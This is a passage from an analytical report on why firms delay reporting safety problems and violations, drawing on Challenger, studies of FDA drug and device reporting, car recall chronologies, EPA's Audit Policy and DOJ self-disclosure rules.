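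Employees' lack of power comes up repeatedly as a reason they soften or withhold bad news. Carrier Management (2014), summarising 14 studies of software projects, attributes the positive spin in reports to senior managers mainly to employees' weaker position. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries, in which a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence. Agreement between these different methods is stronger evidence than another student experiment would be.

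Employees' reluctance to pass on bad news doesn't necessarily make a company late to report it. A firm can route every technician's log entry straight to a safety office, so that nobody has to deliver bad news to anyone they know. Bad news can also reach the top of an organisation and go no further. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* gives the example of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, which failed at its launch in October 2013. Consultants had given a clear warning in late March, and some senior White House officials heard about it in April. Some members of Congress complained that they were still hearing in September that the project was on track.

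The experiments are therefore good evidence that people who don't plan to conceal anything will hold back or soften bad news, and that managers can make this better or worse. They don't justify applying a figure such as 0.8 to a particular company. To show that silence delayed a given report, an investigator has to find out who knew what and whom they told, as later inquiries did at General Motors and the telecoms company Optus.

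### Challenger

The most influential study of that kind is *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a 1996 book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers had known since 1981 that flights could damage the O-rings. Vaughan rejected the usual explanation that managers at NASA, the US space agency, knowingly risked lives to keep to their schedule.

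Vaughan reconstructed a sequence that recurred over several years. After a flight, engineers would find damage that the design did not allow for. They treated it as a possible danger, analysed it, and found reasons to think the joint would still hold, such as a safety margin in tests or a second O-ring behind the first. They then formally accepted the risk. Once the next shuttle came back safely, engineers treated damage of that size as normal and judged later damage against it. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. In her account, people mostly followed the rules and documented what they did, and few thought they were taking a reckless chance.

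The division of work then kept any one person from seeing the whole problem, which Vaughan called *structural secrecy*. NASA's review before each launch had four levels, from the contractor up to headquarters, and each level received a more condensed account than the one below. On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged them, and Thiokol's managers conferred in private and withdrew the advice. The presidential commission found that the officials who gave final approval never knew about the original objection.

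Critics mostly dispute how innocent this was. The commission thought that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems in-house and try to solve them there instead of reporting them upward. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan used culture to explain what should be explained by power, since managers under pressure had overruled engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, lectured for years on the decision, which he regarded as unethical. Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who flies experimental machines has to accept some anomalies, and researchers seldom study the ones that did no harm.

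Vaughan's account seems stronger on the years before the launch than on the last evening, when people did object but others with more authority prevailed. The earlier years may matter more for the timing of reports. If each problem the organisation accepts becomes part of what it considers normal, the evidence never looks clearly worse than it did the day before. At the boiler company, the first stuck valve might cause alarm, but by the tenth, staff might see it as routine. A reporting clock that starts only when the company determines that it has a defect may then never start.

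### Warnings without numbers

Thiokol's engineers also lost the argument because they couldn't put a number on their concern. They wanted no launch below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. After that flight, Boisjoly had seen unusually heavy soot behind a seal, a sign that gas had got past it. He later testified that he was asked to quantify his concern and had no data to do so, but knew that the cold was "away from goodness". A Marshall manager pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Vaughan explains that NASA's reviews expected quantitative arguments and gave little weight to an engineer's observations or intuition. Steven Feldman, in his 2004 article *The Culture of Objectivity*, blamed this reliance on quantification for the loss of Columbia in 2003 as well.

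Managers did not hold reassuring claims to the same standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, heard working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000 with very little evidence.

The demand for data was reasonable in itself. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed the records that existed before the launch, including flights with no O-ring damage, which the engineers had left out of their comparison. They estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F to be at least 13%. So the risk could have been quantified, although it hadn't been that evening. Someone who asks for numbers could also provide a statistician and hold the launch until the numbers are ready.

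People tend to give more weight to information that comes as a number, even when nobody requires numbers. *Does Counting Change What Counts?* (Linda Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments on managerial, policy and consumer choices. Each choice involved a trade-off between two considerations, and the experiments varied which one was shown as a number and which as words or a picture. Participants shifted towards the option that did better on the consideration shown as a number. In a company, the cost of a recall or a missed launch date usually comes as a number, while an early warning may be an engineer's remark that something looks wrong. EPA's rule for chemicals removes some of the disadvantage of warnings without numbers, because it lets the severity of a possible harm make up for missing evidence about its likelihood.

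### Findings that nobody writes down

Lawyers sometimes have a reason to keep a finding off paper, because a written report can become evidence against the company that paid for it. In the United States, *attorney–client privilege* lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice out of court, and a related rule protects documents prepared for expected litigation. Reports that fall outside these rules don't get this protection, and neither do the underlying facts.

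Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods studied how legal privilege affects companies' responses to cyberattacks in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, a 2023 article based on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. After an attack, companies often have an outside lawyer hire and direct the technical investigators. To protect privilege, these lawyers may restrict who in the company sees the findings, tell investigators not to recommend improvements, or ask them not to write a report. They may also refuse to share documents with insurers and regulators.

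In 2020, a court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a forensic report on its 2019 data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for ordinary business reasons. The judge noted that the bank had sent the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant. Such rulings worry lawyers, and a careful one could conclude that sharing a report with regulators makes it harder to withhold in a lawsuit.

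Interviews can't show how often this delays a report, and lawyers may also speed one up, since they are the most likely to know the deadline. But a safety committee that has nothing in writing will find it harder to decide whether a threshold has been met. One remedy is to involve someone with a financial reason to want a written record. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers of AI agents encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim.

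The boiler company's lawyer might advise the safety committee to hear the laboratory's results by telephone. The regulator could still ask what the company knew in May, but would have to rely on what each person on the call remembered.

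## How late firms report: drugs, medical devices and car recalls

US regulators hold millions of reports that show both when a company learned of a problem and when the regulator received the report. Researchers have used such dates to measure delay in three industries. Drug and medical device companies send most reports on time, but many of the late ones arrive months late. Carmakers' legal deadline starts only when someone determines that a safety defect exists. They take between four months and two years on average, depending on the company, to issue a recall after first becoming aware of a problem.

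### Drugs

Drug companies provide the clearest test of late reporting, because their 15-day deadline starts when they receive the information and they have nothing to decide first. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (2015), by Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic, examined about 1.6 million initial reports of such events that companies sent to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines agency, between January 2004 and June 2014. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*, 160,383 of the reports, or 9.9%, missed the deadline, and 40,464 of those concerned patients who had died.

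Companies were late more often when the patient had died. The table combines figures from The Pharmaceutical Journal with figures from *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015), which was written for the university where Marinovic works. The last row shows what remains after the first two.

| Time from the company's receipt to the FDA's | Patient died | Patient did not die |
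|---|---|---|
| Within 15 days | 88.3% | 90.7% |
| 16 to 90 days | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| More than 90 days | 5.3% | 4.1% |

A gap of 2.4 percentage points is small, but the counts imply that companies sent roughly 346,000 reports of deaths. If they had sent those on time as often as the rest, about 8,300 more would have reached the FDA by the deadline.

Reports of deaths might also differ from other reports in ways unrelated to the death. Ma and his colleagues adjusted for several of these differences, which MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events* lists as the patient's age, sex and weight, whether the patient was taking other medicines, who had told the manufacturer, and whether the report was on paper. Reports of deaths were still more likely to be late. The list does not include the company or the drug, so part of the gap could come from a few companies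 that are slow to report and sell medicines to very sick people.

Marinovic told Andrews that either the regulations are unreasonable or the FDA enforces them weakly. Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published the study, blamed weak enforcement. She pointed out that the FDA had taken no disciplinary action against companies that missed the deadline, though it had sent some of them warning letters about their reporting.

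### Medical devices

Device makers normally have 30 days from the date they become aware of a death, serious injury or malfunction. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, measured how long they took, using every initial report that manufacturers sent to the FDA's device database between September 2019 and December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the counts:

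| Report | Number | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |
| Total | 4,432,548 | |

Of the reports, 600,497, or 13.5%, were demonstrably late, and two-thirds of those were more than six months old when they arrived. BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline also includes the undated ones. The true share of late reports could be from 13.5%, if every undated report was on time, to 29%, if none was. Among reports with usable dates, it is 16%. That figure may be slightly too low, because companies have only five working days to report some urgent hazards. MedTech Dive notes that the database doesn't identify those reports, so a report that took three weeks counts as on time even if the company should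 have sent it in one.

Three of the 3,028 manufacturers in the data filed more than half of the late reports. Becton Dickinson accounted for 25.2% of them, Medtronic for 19.5% and Dentsply for 10.1% (Schneider, 2025, *Study*). The overall rate of late reporting is therefore a poor guide to how most of the manufacturers report.

A spokesperson for Becton Dickinson, which makes infusion pumps, told MedTech Dive that the reports followed an inspection in March 2020, after which the company reviewed 2 million service records dating from 2018. He said the company had found the events in its own records, and that they were not customer complaints it had put off forwarding. The boiler company's technician made the same kind of entry on 10 March. Becton Dickinson had the information from the day someone wrote the service record, but quite possibly nobody there had recognised it as something to report.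 The reports count as late only because the company gave the FDA the earlier dates; they would have appeared on time if it had dated them from the review.

Late reports also tend to arrive in batches. Schneider describes one glucose monitor whose maker sent a steady flow of on-time reports, then sent all the late ones together in the month it recalled the device. That monitor accounted for about 42,000 late reports, or 7% of those in the study. Alexander Everhart, the study's lead author, said in AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) that such companies may be "sitting on this information, maybe not in a nefarious way".

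The batches are evidence about why the reports were late. If companies were late because each event took a long time to check, the reports should have trickled in as the checks finished. The arrival of tens of thousands in one month suggests that something released them all at once. That could have been either a decision to stop withholding them or a search through old files prompted by the recall.

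The pandemic, which covers most of the study period, may also explain some batches. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* identified 2,080 dental implant reports that apparently came in bulk from one manufacturer. They contained stock wording about storing reports of non-fatal injuries in line with the FDA's pandemic guidance. That is a tiny number compared with 600,497, but other companies may also have stored reports.

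### Car recalls

*The Recall Decision Exposed* (Astvansh, Ball and Josefy, 2021) uses the chronologies that 27 carmakers filed with NHTSA, the road safety agency, for 2,120 US recalls between 2009 and 2018. It treats the first date in each chronology as the day the carmaker became aware of the problem, and counts the days from then until the recall.

The average time from awareness to recall ranged from 124 days at Jaguar to 733 at Suzuki. Times also varied widely within companies. General Motors made 198 of the recalls, the quickest 5 days after awareness and the slowest 2,581 days (about seven years) after. Recalls took longer when they covered more vehicles and when NHTSA had pushed for them. Astvansh and colleagues suspect that the agency steps in after a manufacturer has delayed. But a defect that is hard to prove would also take a long time and lead to a dispute with the agency, so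 this pattern doesn't show who was at fault.

About four in ten of the chronologies gave no exact first day, only something like "mid-June", so the researchers had to choose one. An error of a couple of weeks hardly matters when the averages are several hundred days. A bigger concern is that each company writes its own chronology and could give a first date that is too late. To check, Astvansh and colleagues searched more than 1.6 million complaints that NHTSA had received. They found complaints about the same defect from before the company's stated awareness date for only 21 of the 2,120 recalls, and using those earlier dates would add only 4.5 days to the average.

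This is reassuring about problems that drivers reported to NHTSA, but less so about those a company learned of from its own engineers or from warranty claims, which NHTSA's complaints file would not contain. A manufacturer that withheld a test result for a year and began its chronology after that would pass the check.

Eilert and colleagues (2017) measured recall delay from the day NHTSA opened a formal investigation. According to Astvansh and colleagues, that study covered 381 investigations and 201 associated recalls between 1999 and 2012. On that measure Toyota was the fastest manufacturer, averaging 214 days. In the later dataset, measured from its own awareness date, Toyota averaged 429 days and was among the slowest. The two samples cover different recalls and mostly different years, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a company can easily act quickly after an investigation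 opens even if it was slow before then.

Eilert and colleagues found that carmakers took longer to recall vehicles with more severe defects. They also found that stock market investors punished delay, which should have given carmakers a reason to act sooner.

### Which regulators collect the awareness date

All these measurements depend on someone recording when the company first knew of the problem. US regulators differ a good deal in whether they ask for that date and what they do with it.

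| Product | Awareness date | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | On each report, as the date of first receipt | Companies can misstate it, and the FDA has sent letters accusing some of doing so |
| Medical devices | On most reports, as the date of notification | Missing or invalid in 15.5% of them |
| Cars | In the chronology, as free text | NHTSA does not analyse it |
| Toys | None in the data behind the main study | Researchers have to start from the first sale |

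The FDA could improve the device figures at little cost by making the notification date compulsory on electronic forms, as Everhart and colleagues propose. This would prevent blanks but not false entries. NHTSA already has the dates, but a senior official there told Astvansh and colleagues that the agency did not use the chronologies because they were too long and unstructured to break into separate events. The researchers needed twelve assistants and four months to do this, working through 82,785 files. So for years NHTSA collected evidence of how long each manufacturer had known about each defect but had no practical way to compare manufacturers.

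strategy+business describes a study of 528 toy recalls by 216 firms between 1993 and 2008, which timed each recall from the day the toy first went on sale. That period includes the time before anyone knew the toy was dangerous, so a long time to recall could mean that the company was slow or that the defect took years to appear.

For consumer products generally, the date a company learned of a risk becomes public when the regulator fines it for reporting late. *Hazardous Waits*, Lincoln's study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, put the average delay in such cases at 993 days. The regulator presumably fines the worst offenders, so this average is a poor guide to how long ordinary companies wait. Lincoln mainly criticised the regulator, which typically took nearly seven months to tell the public after learning of a dangerous product.

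### Waiting for a better moment

A firm that has decided on a recall can still choose when to announce it. *Hiding in the Herd*, by George Ball, Kaitlin Wowak and others, studies whether carmakers wait for a competitor to go first. The researchers used a statistical model to look for clusters, in which one company's recall sets off others, among 3,117 car recalls between 1966 and 2013. According to Ratchet+Wrench's *Study*, 73% of recalls fell into clusters, which lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls on average. The first company in a cluster had a 67% larger fall in its share price than the companies that followed. In an account from the Kelley School of Business, Ball interprets the findings to mean that carmakers "consciously or unconsciously" delay until they can hide among others.

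The averages alone don't show much, since 3,117 recalls over 48 years come to about six in any 34 days. The case for clustering therefore depends on the model. Clusters also have innocent causes. Astvansh and colleagues found that 47% of recalls involved a supplier, and when one carmaker recalls a part, others that buy from the same supplier have good reason to check theirs. The difference in share prices is better evidence of a motive, because it means companies can gain by following. ExpertFile's *Study of auto recalls shows carmakers delay announcements* adds that this advantage fades as a cluster goes on, so a company that wants it has to follow quickly.

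Even if carmakers hide in this way, that can't explain most of the delay. The figures imply around 300 clusters in 48 years, or one every two months, with gaps of three or four weeks between them. A company waiting for a competitor to go first would usually wait weeks, but the average delays in the chronologies range from four months to two years.

Sales give a company a reason to wait longer. *Before It's Too Late* (Mao, Dong and Lee, 2022) models a manufacturer that finds a defect and chooses how hard to investigate it and when to recall the product. Sales follow the Bass model, a standard curve in which early buyers influence later ones, so sales rise, peak and then fall. In the model, a recall damages only future sales.

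Mao and colleagues find that a firm will consider delaying a recall when it notices the defect early, when publicity would hurt sales badly, and when its profit margin is high relative to the cost of a recall. Other firms recall at once. Suppose a carmaker expects to earn 100 in profit from the remaining sales of a model, and a recall would cut those sales by a fifth. Recalling now would cost it 20 in lost profit, but waiting until half of those sales are made would reduce the loss to 10. If the defect turns up when only 10 of profit remains, waiting can save at most 2. The carmaker must weigh the saving against any penalty for the delay and the cost of repairing the extra cars it sells in the meantime, so waiting suits a car with a high profit margin and a cheap repair.

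More worryingly, a manufacturer that would consider delay investigates less, and it cuts its effort further when the defect is more likely to lead to a recall. It looks less hard because it would probably find something. Bogachek's managers declined to look for weaknesses in their accounts partly for the opposite reason, that they would probably find none.

Mao and colleagues tested the model's implications on car industry data and report that the data support them. *Product Recall Delay and Product Cycle*, which uses a similar model, found that only recalls early in a product's life significantly affected its later sales. That pattern would make delay profitable, but it doesn't show that any firm delayed for that reason.

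The regulator can also make an early report more damaging to a firm than it needs to be. NHTSA announces every investigation it opens, while its British counterpart announces a defect only after investigating and confirming it. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) compares the two policies in a model where a manufacturer privately receives an imperfect sign of a defect. If the manufacturer reports the sign, the regulator decides whether to investigate. If it keeps quiet, consumers may complain later and the regulator may investigate anyway.

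Under both policies, the manufacturer conceals a defect that very likely exists but would do only moderate harm. The policies differ when the defect is only moderately likely to exist but would do serious harm. The manufacturer then conceals it under the American policy and reports it under the British one, because a public investigation drives away buyers even if it finds nothing. A firm that knows of a risk but hasn't quantified it is in a very similar position. The same effect appeared in the month's inquiry, where the cost of a groundless report mattered more than any penalty.

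Cho and colleagues suggest, among other things, that the regulator keep its investigation confidential when the potential harm is serious, or announce only those investigations that get past a preliminary stage. While an investigation is confidential, however, people keep buying and driving the car without a warning. In the model, the American policy does better overall only when the harm and the cost of a recall are both very high and the defect probably exists. As evidence for the model, Cho and colleagues note that most recent high-profile cover-ups came to light in the United States, not Britain. This evidence is weak because the United States has a much larger car market and prosecutors who pursue such cases.

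### Are the worst events slower to report?

The drug data and Eilert's study both link severity with delay, which raises the obvious suspicion that companies hold back the news that would hurt them most. Companies sometimes do this. Cho and colleagues recount that US prosecutors found Toyota had known by 2007 about the defect behind its unintended acceleration cases and had decided not to tell NHTSA. Toyota paid $1.2 billion in 2014 to settle. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* reports that three drug companies paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines over four drugs, partly for failing to inform the FDA and doctors of serious reactions. But those findings came from investigations of particular companies, and nobody has investigated the 40,464 late reports of deaths in that way.

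A company may also spend longer checking a report of a death, as Ma and his colleagues suggested. Kenneth Getz, a drug development researcher at Tufts University who was not involved in the study, told Reuters Health, in a story republished by The Rheumatologist, that verification takes a lot of work and that speed should not come before accuracy. This is a plausible explanation for the delay but doesn't justify it, because the rule requires companies to report first and investigate afterwards. Extra checking also explains a delay of three weeks better than one of three months, and deaths were over-represented among the very late reports too.

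Or the worst cases may be harder to recognise. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* compared reactions that were already known with ones that were new. For three drugs with known reactions, the median time from the start of the reaction to the FDA's receipt of a report was between 99 and 126 days. For three drugs with unknown reactions, it was between 173 and 328 days, and it fell to between 16 and 87 days after the FDA issued an advisory. People seem to report much faster once they can recognise the reaction. These times include how long a doctor took to suspect the drug, though. Ma and his colleagues measured from when the company received the report, so slow recognition is less likely to explain the delays they found.

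Medical devices are awkward for all three accounts. From BMJ Group's counts, manufacturers were demonstrably late with 7.4% of reports of deaths, 12.8% of reports of injuries and 14.0% of reports of malfunctions. If companies generally withheld the worst news, or generally needed longer to check it, the order should be the other way round. (The comparison is rough, because undated reports are in the totals and may not be spread evenly, and MedTech Dive notes that reports often misclassify deaths as injuries or malfunctions.)

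One possible reason is that a death involving a device is hard to hide. Certain health facilities must also report to the FDA, so a manufacturer that doesn't report a death in hospital risks the agency hearing of it from someone else. In the economic models, a high chance of discovery makes a firm report. But a pump fault that harmed nobody may be recorded only in a service record. This explanation is a guess, but it would also explain why a company finds so many late reports when it searches its old files.

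Sorting the same reports by the device's risk class shows the opposite pattern. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for the highest-risk class and 6.9% for the lowest. Since 13 devices produced more than half of all late reports, a few products might account for much of that gap. Still, this one dataset can be used to support both the claim that severity slows reporting and the claim that it speeds it up.

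With cars, Eilert's result can't be explained by manufacturers hiding defects from the regulator, because the measured time began when NHTSA was already investigating. A severe defect might take longer to diagnose, or the manufacturer might fight harder against an expensive recall. The chronologies give some support to the first explanation, since larger recalls took more steps and more time. However, more steps did not always mean more delay. Recalls that involved a supplier also had more steps but were not clearly slower, and Fiat Chrysler reported more steps than almost any other manufacturer but decided comparatively fast.

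The severity of a problem probably has no single effect on how long firms take to report it. A more serious problem takes more work to investigate and gives the firm more to lose by reporting it, but other people are also more likely to notice it. Which effect is stronger seems to differ between industries. Firms withheld what they knew in some notorious cases, but slow checking and disorganised records are at least as likely to explain the average delay, and dates alone can't distinguish these causes from withholding.

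### Reports that never arrive

Every figure so far covers only problems that companies eventually reported. Other incidents appear in no record, because nobody detected them or nobody disclosed them. The number of these incidents is called the *dark figure*.

A late rate counts only the events a company reports, so a company can look worse after becoming more honest. If a company learns of 1,000 events and reports 900 on time and 100 late, its late rate is 10%. If another company also learns of 1,000 events but reports 900 on time and discards the rest, its late rate is 0%. If it later reports the missing 100, its late rate rises to 10%. This may partly explain why Becton Dickinson tops the list.

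The 15-day rule covers only serious events, so a drug company that classes a serious event as minor removes it from the count. Karaca-Mandic told Becker's Hospital Review that the study probably understates the problem for this reason (*Research reveals drug manufacturers delay reporting patient harm to FDA*). The FDA has accused companies of this practice in warning letters.

Nobody knows how many reports are missing. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries that found a median under-reporting rate of 94% for adverse drug reactions. That figure isn't specific to manufacturers, who can't forward reports they never receive. But it is far larger than the 10% of reports that arrive late, so if companies were responsible for even a modest share of the missing reports, that share would matter more than all the late reports in the FDA's files.

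Recall data have the same gap. The chronologies omit defects that a carmaker knew about in 2018 but had not issued a recall for by the end of that year, as well as defects for which it never issued one. The slowest cases are the most likely to be missing, so the averages probably understate how long companies wait.

This also complicates one of the remedies that Everhart and colleagues propose, that the FDA or an independent body publish a list of the manufacturers with the most late reports. The publicity might well make companies report new events more promptly. But a company with many old, unreported events could stay off the list by never reporting them.

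## What leads firms to report themselves

If publicity gives a company a reason to hide past incidents, a regulator can make reporting them less risky or less work. Regulators usually offer lower penalties to companies that report themselves. Other schemes protect the employee who files the report, or require only a few lines at first.

### EPA's Audit Policy

Researchers have looked most closely at EPA's Audit Policy, introduced in 1995. A company that finds its own violation, promptly reports it to EPA and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though EPA can still claim whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Under the revised policy of 2000, the company has 21 days to disclose, starting when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred.

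In *Turning Themselves In* (2005), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel compared facilities that disclosed violations under the policy with facilities that didn't. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or when EPA had singled them out for extra scrutiny. Larger facilities were also more likely to disclose.

Short and Toffel also tested two kinds of state law. Immunity laws spare companies some penalties for violations they disclose, while privilege laws let them keep their internal audits confidential. They found some evidence that immunity laws led to more disclosures and none that privilege laws did. A company that reports a violation to the EPA has already revealed it, so it probably values protection from penalties more than keeping its audits confidential.

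Stretesky got a different result in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*. He compared 551 companies that had disclosed at least one violation with companies that had disclosed none, and found no evidence that inspections or enforcement raised the odds of disclosure. One possible reason is that he studied whole companies. An inspection at one plant may worry its manager without anyone at headquarters hearing of it. An earlier study by Stretesky and Gabriel (2005) instead compared companies that had disclosed violations with companies whose Clean Air Act violations regulators had uncovered, and found that companies in heavily inspected industries and regions were more likely to have disclosed their violations themselves.

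On balance, the evidence suggests that companies report their own violations when they expect to be caught, as economic models predict. But inspectors tend to visit plants they already suspect, and those plants may have more violations to report. A visit may also prompt managers to check their records and find violations they hadn't known about. Either would lead to more disclosures from inspected plants, even if inspections didn't make anyone more willing to report.

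### What companies disclosed, and what happened next

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations disclosed under the policy with those that EPA detected by its standard methods, and found that the disclosed violations were mostly minor. Stretesky similarly found that companies used the policy more for breaches of reporting requirements than for serious emissions. This is partly because the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico also raised the possibility that companies confess to small violations to distract inspectors from larger ones.

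That tactic would work only if inspectors went easier on companies that confess, and they apparently do. *The consequences of environmental self-policing* (Stafford, 2007) used US data on hazardous waste and found that facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected later. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) also found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that disclosed violations, and that these facilities had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, so the reduced scrutiny was partly justified. The 2011 version of the paper also reports better compliance and environmental performance among disclosers.

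In the 2008 version, Toffel and Short found that the effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but found no evidence of them among facilities with a history of problems. Stafford, however, found that inspections fell more at facilities with poor records, perhaps because they had more inspections to lose. The studies used different data, so both may be right. But if Stafford's result holds generally, a plant with a bad record can somewhat reduce its inspections by reporting a minor violation, such as a missing form.

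### Violations that nobody disclosed

None of these studies can show how many violations stayed hidden, because the comparison group mixes facilities that had nothing to disclose with facilities that knew of a violation and did not disclose it.

A researcher who sees only inspections and disclosures can't tell what share of violators report themselves. Suppose inspectors visit 500 plants and leave another 500 alone, and 30 of the inspected plants later disclose a violation, against 15 of the others. The researcher would report that inspection doubled disclosure. If 60 plants in each group had violations, inspection raised the share of violators that disclosed from 25% to 50%. If 300 plants in each group had violations, it raised the share from 5% to 10%, and 270 inspected plants with violations did not disclose them.

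EPA could narrow the range by inspecting a random sample of plants that had disclosed nothing. That would still miss whatever inspectors can't see, and it would cost money that self-disclosure was supposed to save.

### The prosecutors' offer

In March 2026, the US Department of Justice released its first department-wide policy for corporate criminal cases, covering all except antitrust ones. If a company voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates and puts matters right, prosecutors will decline to charge it unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. The Department says this lets it pursue guilty individuals quickly and secure justice for victims.

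To count as voluntary, a disclosure must reach the Department before prosecutors know of the misconduct or are about to find out. It must also come within a "reasonably prompt" time after the company learns of the misconduct, and LexBlog notes that the company has to prove it was prompt. According to the National Law Review, disclosures made only to regulators or civil enforcement agencies usually don't qualify, though they may earn limited credit.

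A company that cooperates fully can still get fairly lenient terms even if its report doesn't qualify as voluntary. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* describes the terms for such a "near miss". Unless the circumstances are particularly bad, the company gets an agreement not to prosecute that lasts less than three years, no outside monitor and a penalty 50–75% lower.

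"Reasonably prompt" has no fixed time limit, and the letters Gaskin examined don't specify when the clock starts or how long a delay would have been too long. One company got credit after its board told the government about the problem within two weeks of learning of it. Another disclosed while its internal investigation was still under way, which prosecutors noted with approval in their letter.

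Albemarle disclosed its misconduct nine months after confirming it. But Mondaq (2023), which evidently describes the same case without naming the company, reports a delay of 16 months, counted from when the misconduct was discovered. Prosecutors found the disclosure too late.

### An unfinished investigation

Mondaq's *DOJ Doubles Down and Commits to Departmentwide Corporate Enforcement Policy* stresses that the US Department of Justice encourages companies to disclose before they finish investigating. Taryn McDonald, a defence lawyer whom Gaskin interviewed, said that prosecutors want all the relevant facts very early, which is "really hard to do".

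Suppose a company receives a bribery allegation that it thinks is true with probability 0.3. An investigation will settle the matter in six months. If the allegation is true, disclosing in time costs the company 20 and disclosing late costs 60. Reporting an allegation that proves false costs 10. For simplicity, assume nobody else discovers the bribery during the six months.

Reporting now costs 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13. The cost of waiting depends on when the company thinks its time to report started.

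| Company's belief about the clock | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|
| Starts when the investigation confirms the bribery | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
| Equally likely to start at either point | 0.3 × 40 = 12 |
| Starts when the allegation arrives | 0.3 × 60 = 18 |

If the company knew that the clock started with the allegation, it would report now. Because it isn't sure, it waits, and it would keep waiting until it was about 58% confident that prosecutors would count from the allegation. A more nervous company might immediately report an allegation that it would have dismissed after two weeks of checking. Making the rule precise would not by itself bring reports forward, because waiting would be even more attractive if the clock clearly started at confirmation.

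The vagueness does more damage if the investigation confirms the bribery, because the company must then decide whether to disclose without knowing whether it is already late. If it is equally likely to be late or in time, disclosing costs 40 on average. If getting caught costs 100, the company will keep quiet unless it thinks the chance of discovery is at least 40%. Had it known that it was still in time, a 20% chance would have been enough for it to disclose. The terms for near misses reduce this problem because they limit what a company loses by disclosing late.

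*Recalibrating the Disclosure Decision*, advice to companies from the law firm Steptoe, says that whether to disclose depends on the cost of investigating, the probability of detection and how quickly that probability is changing. This is close to the economists' account of the option value of waiting.

A company that waits may also lose the chance to get credit for voluntary disclosure. In one of Gaskin's cases, a former employee of a spirits company copied American and Indian authorities into an email before the company came forward. The company got no credit for voluntary disclosure and paid $19.6 million. SAP, the German software company, also got no such credit, because South African press reports came out before it disclosed. Walmart told prosecutors about misconduct in Brazil, China and India before they knew of it, but got no such credit because they were already investigating the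 company's conduct in Mexico.

The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement* sets a fixed deadline for one situation. If an employee reports misconduct inside the company, the company can still qualify by disclosing it within 120 days of receiving that report, even if the employee went to the Department first. The company can work out the deadline on the day the complaint arrives, and it has less to gain by hoping the employee will stay quiet.

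### Races to confess

Laboratory experiments can show who broke the rules and kept quiet, which field data can't. In *Ordered Leniency* (2020), Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier had participants decide whether to join others in a harmful act and then whether, and how soon, to report themselves. Under some versions of the rules, those who reported early paid a lower fine, which set off what Landeo and Spier call a race to the courthouse. Participants reported promptly, the authority detected more of the harmful acts, and fewer participants committed them.

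*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), by Maria Bigoni and colleagues, tested leniency for price-fixing in an experiment. Participants played competing firms that could agree on prices and later report the agreement. Fewer cartels formed when those who reported received leniency, but the cartels that did form were more stable. Prices fell only when participants were rewarded for reporting, with the reward paid from the others' fines.

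In another experiment, *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), Bigoni and colleagues found that when leniency was available, high fines discouraged cartels even if the authority had no chance of detecting them itself. Participants mainly feared that their partners would report them.

A boiler company with a sticking valve has no partner of this kind, so these results probably overstate what leniency would do for most safety risks. The nearest equivalents are an employee who might go to the regulator or a supplier that makes the same valve for other companies. An overseer that wants to start a race to report could make reporting easier for such employees and suppliers.

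### Does leniency reward wrongdoing?

In the model of reduced sanctions described earlier, companies that report their own violations pay a penalty equal to the average penalty for staying silent. The reduction therefore doesn't weaken deterrence, though many people would object that these companies have still broken the law. Actual schemes are often more generous, since they waive the whole fine.

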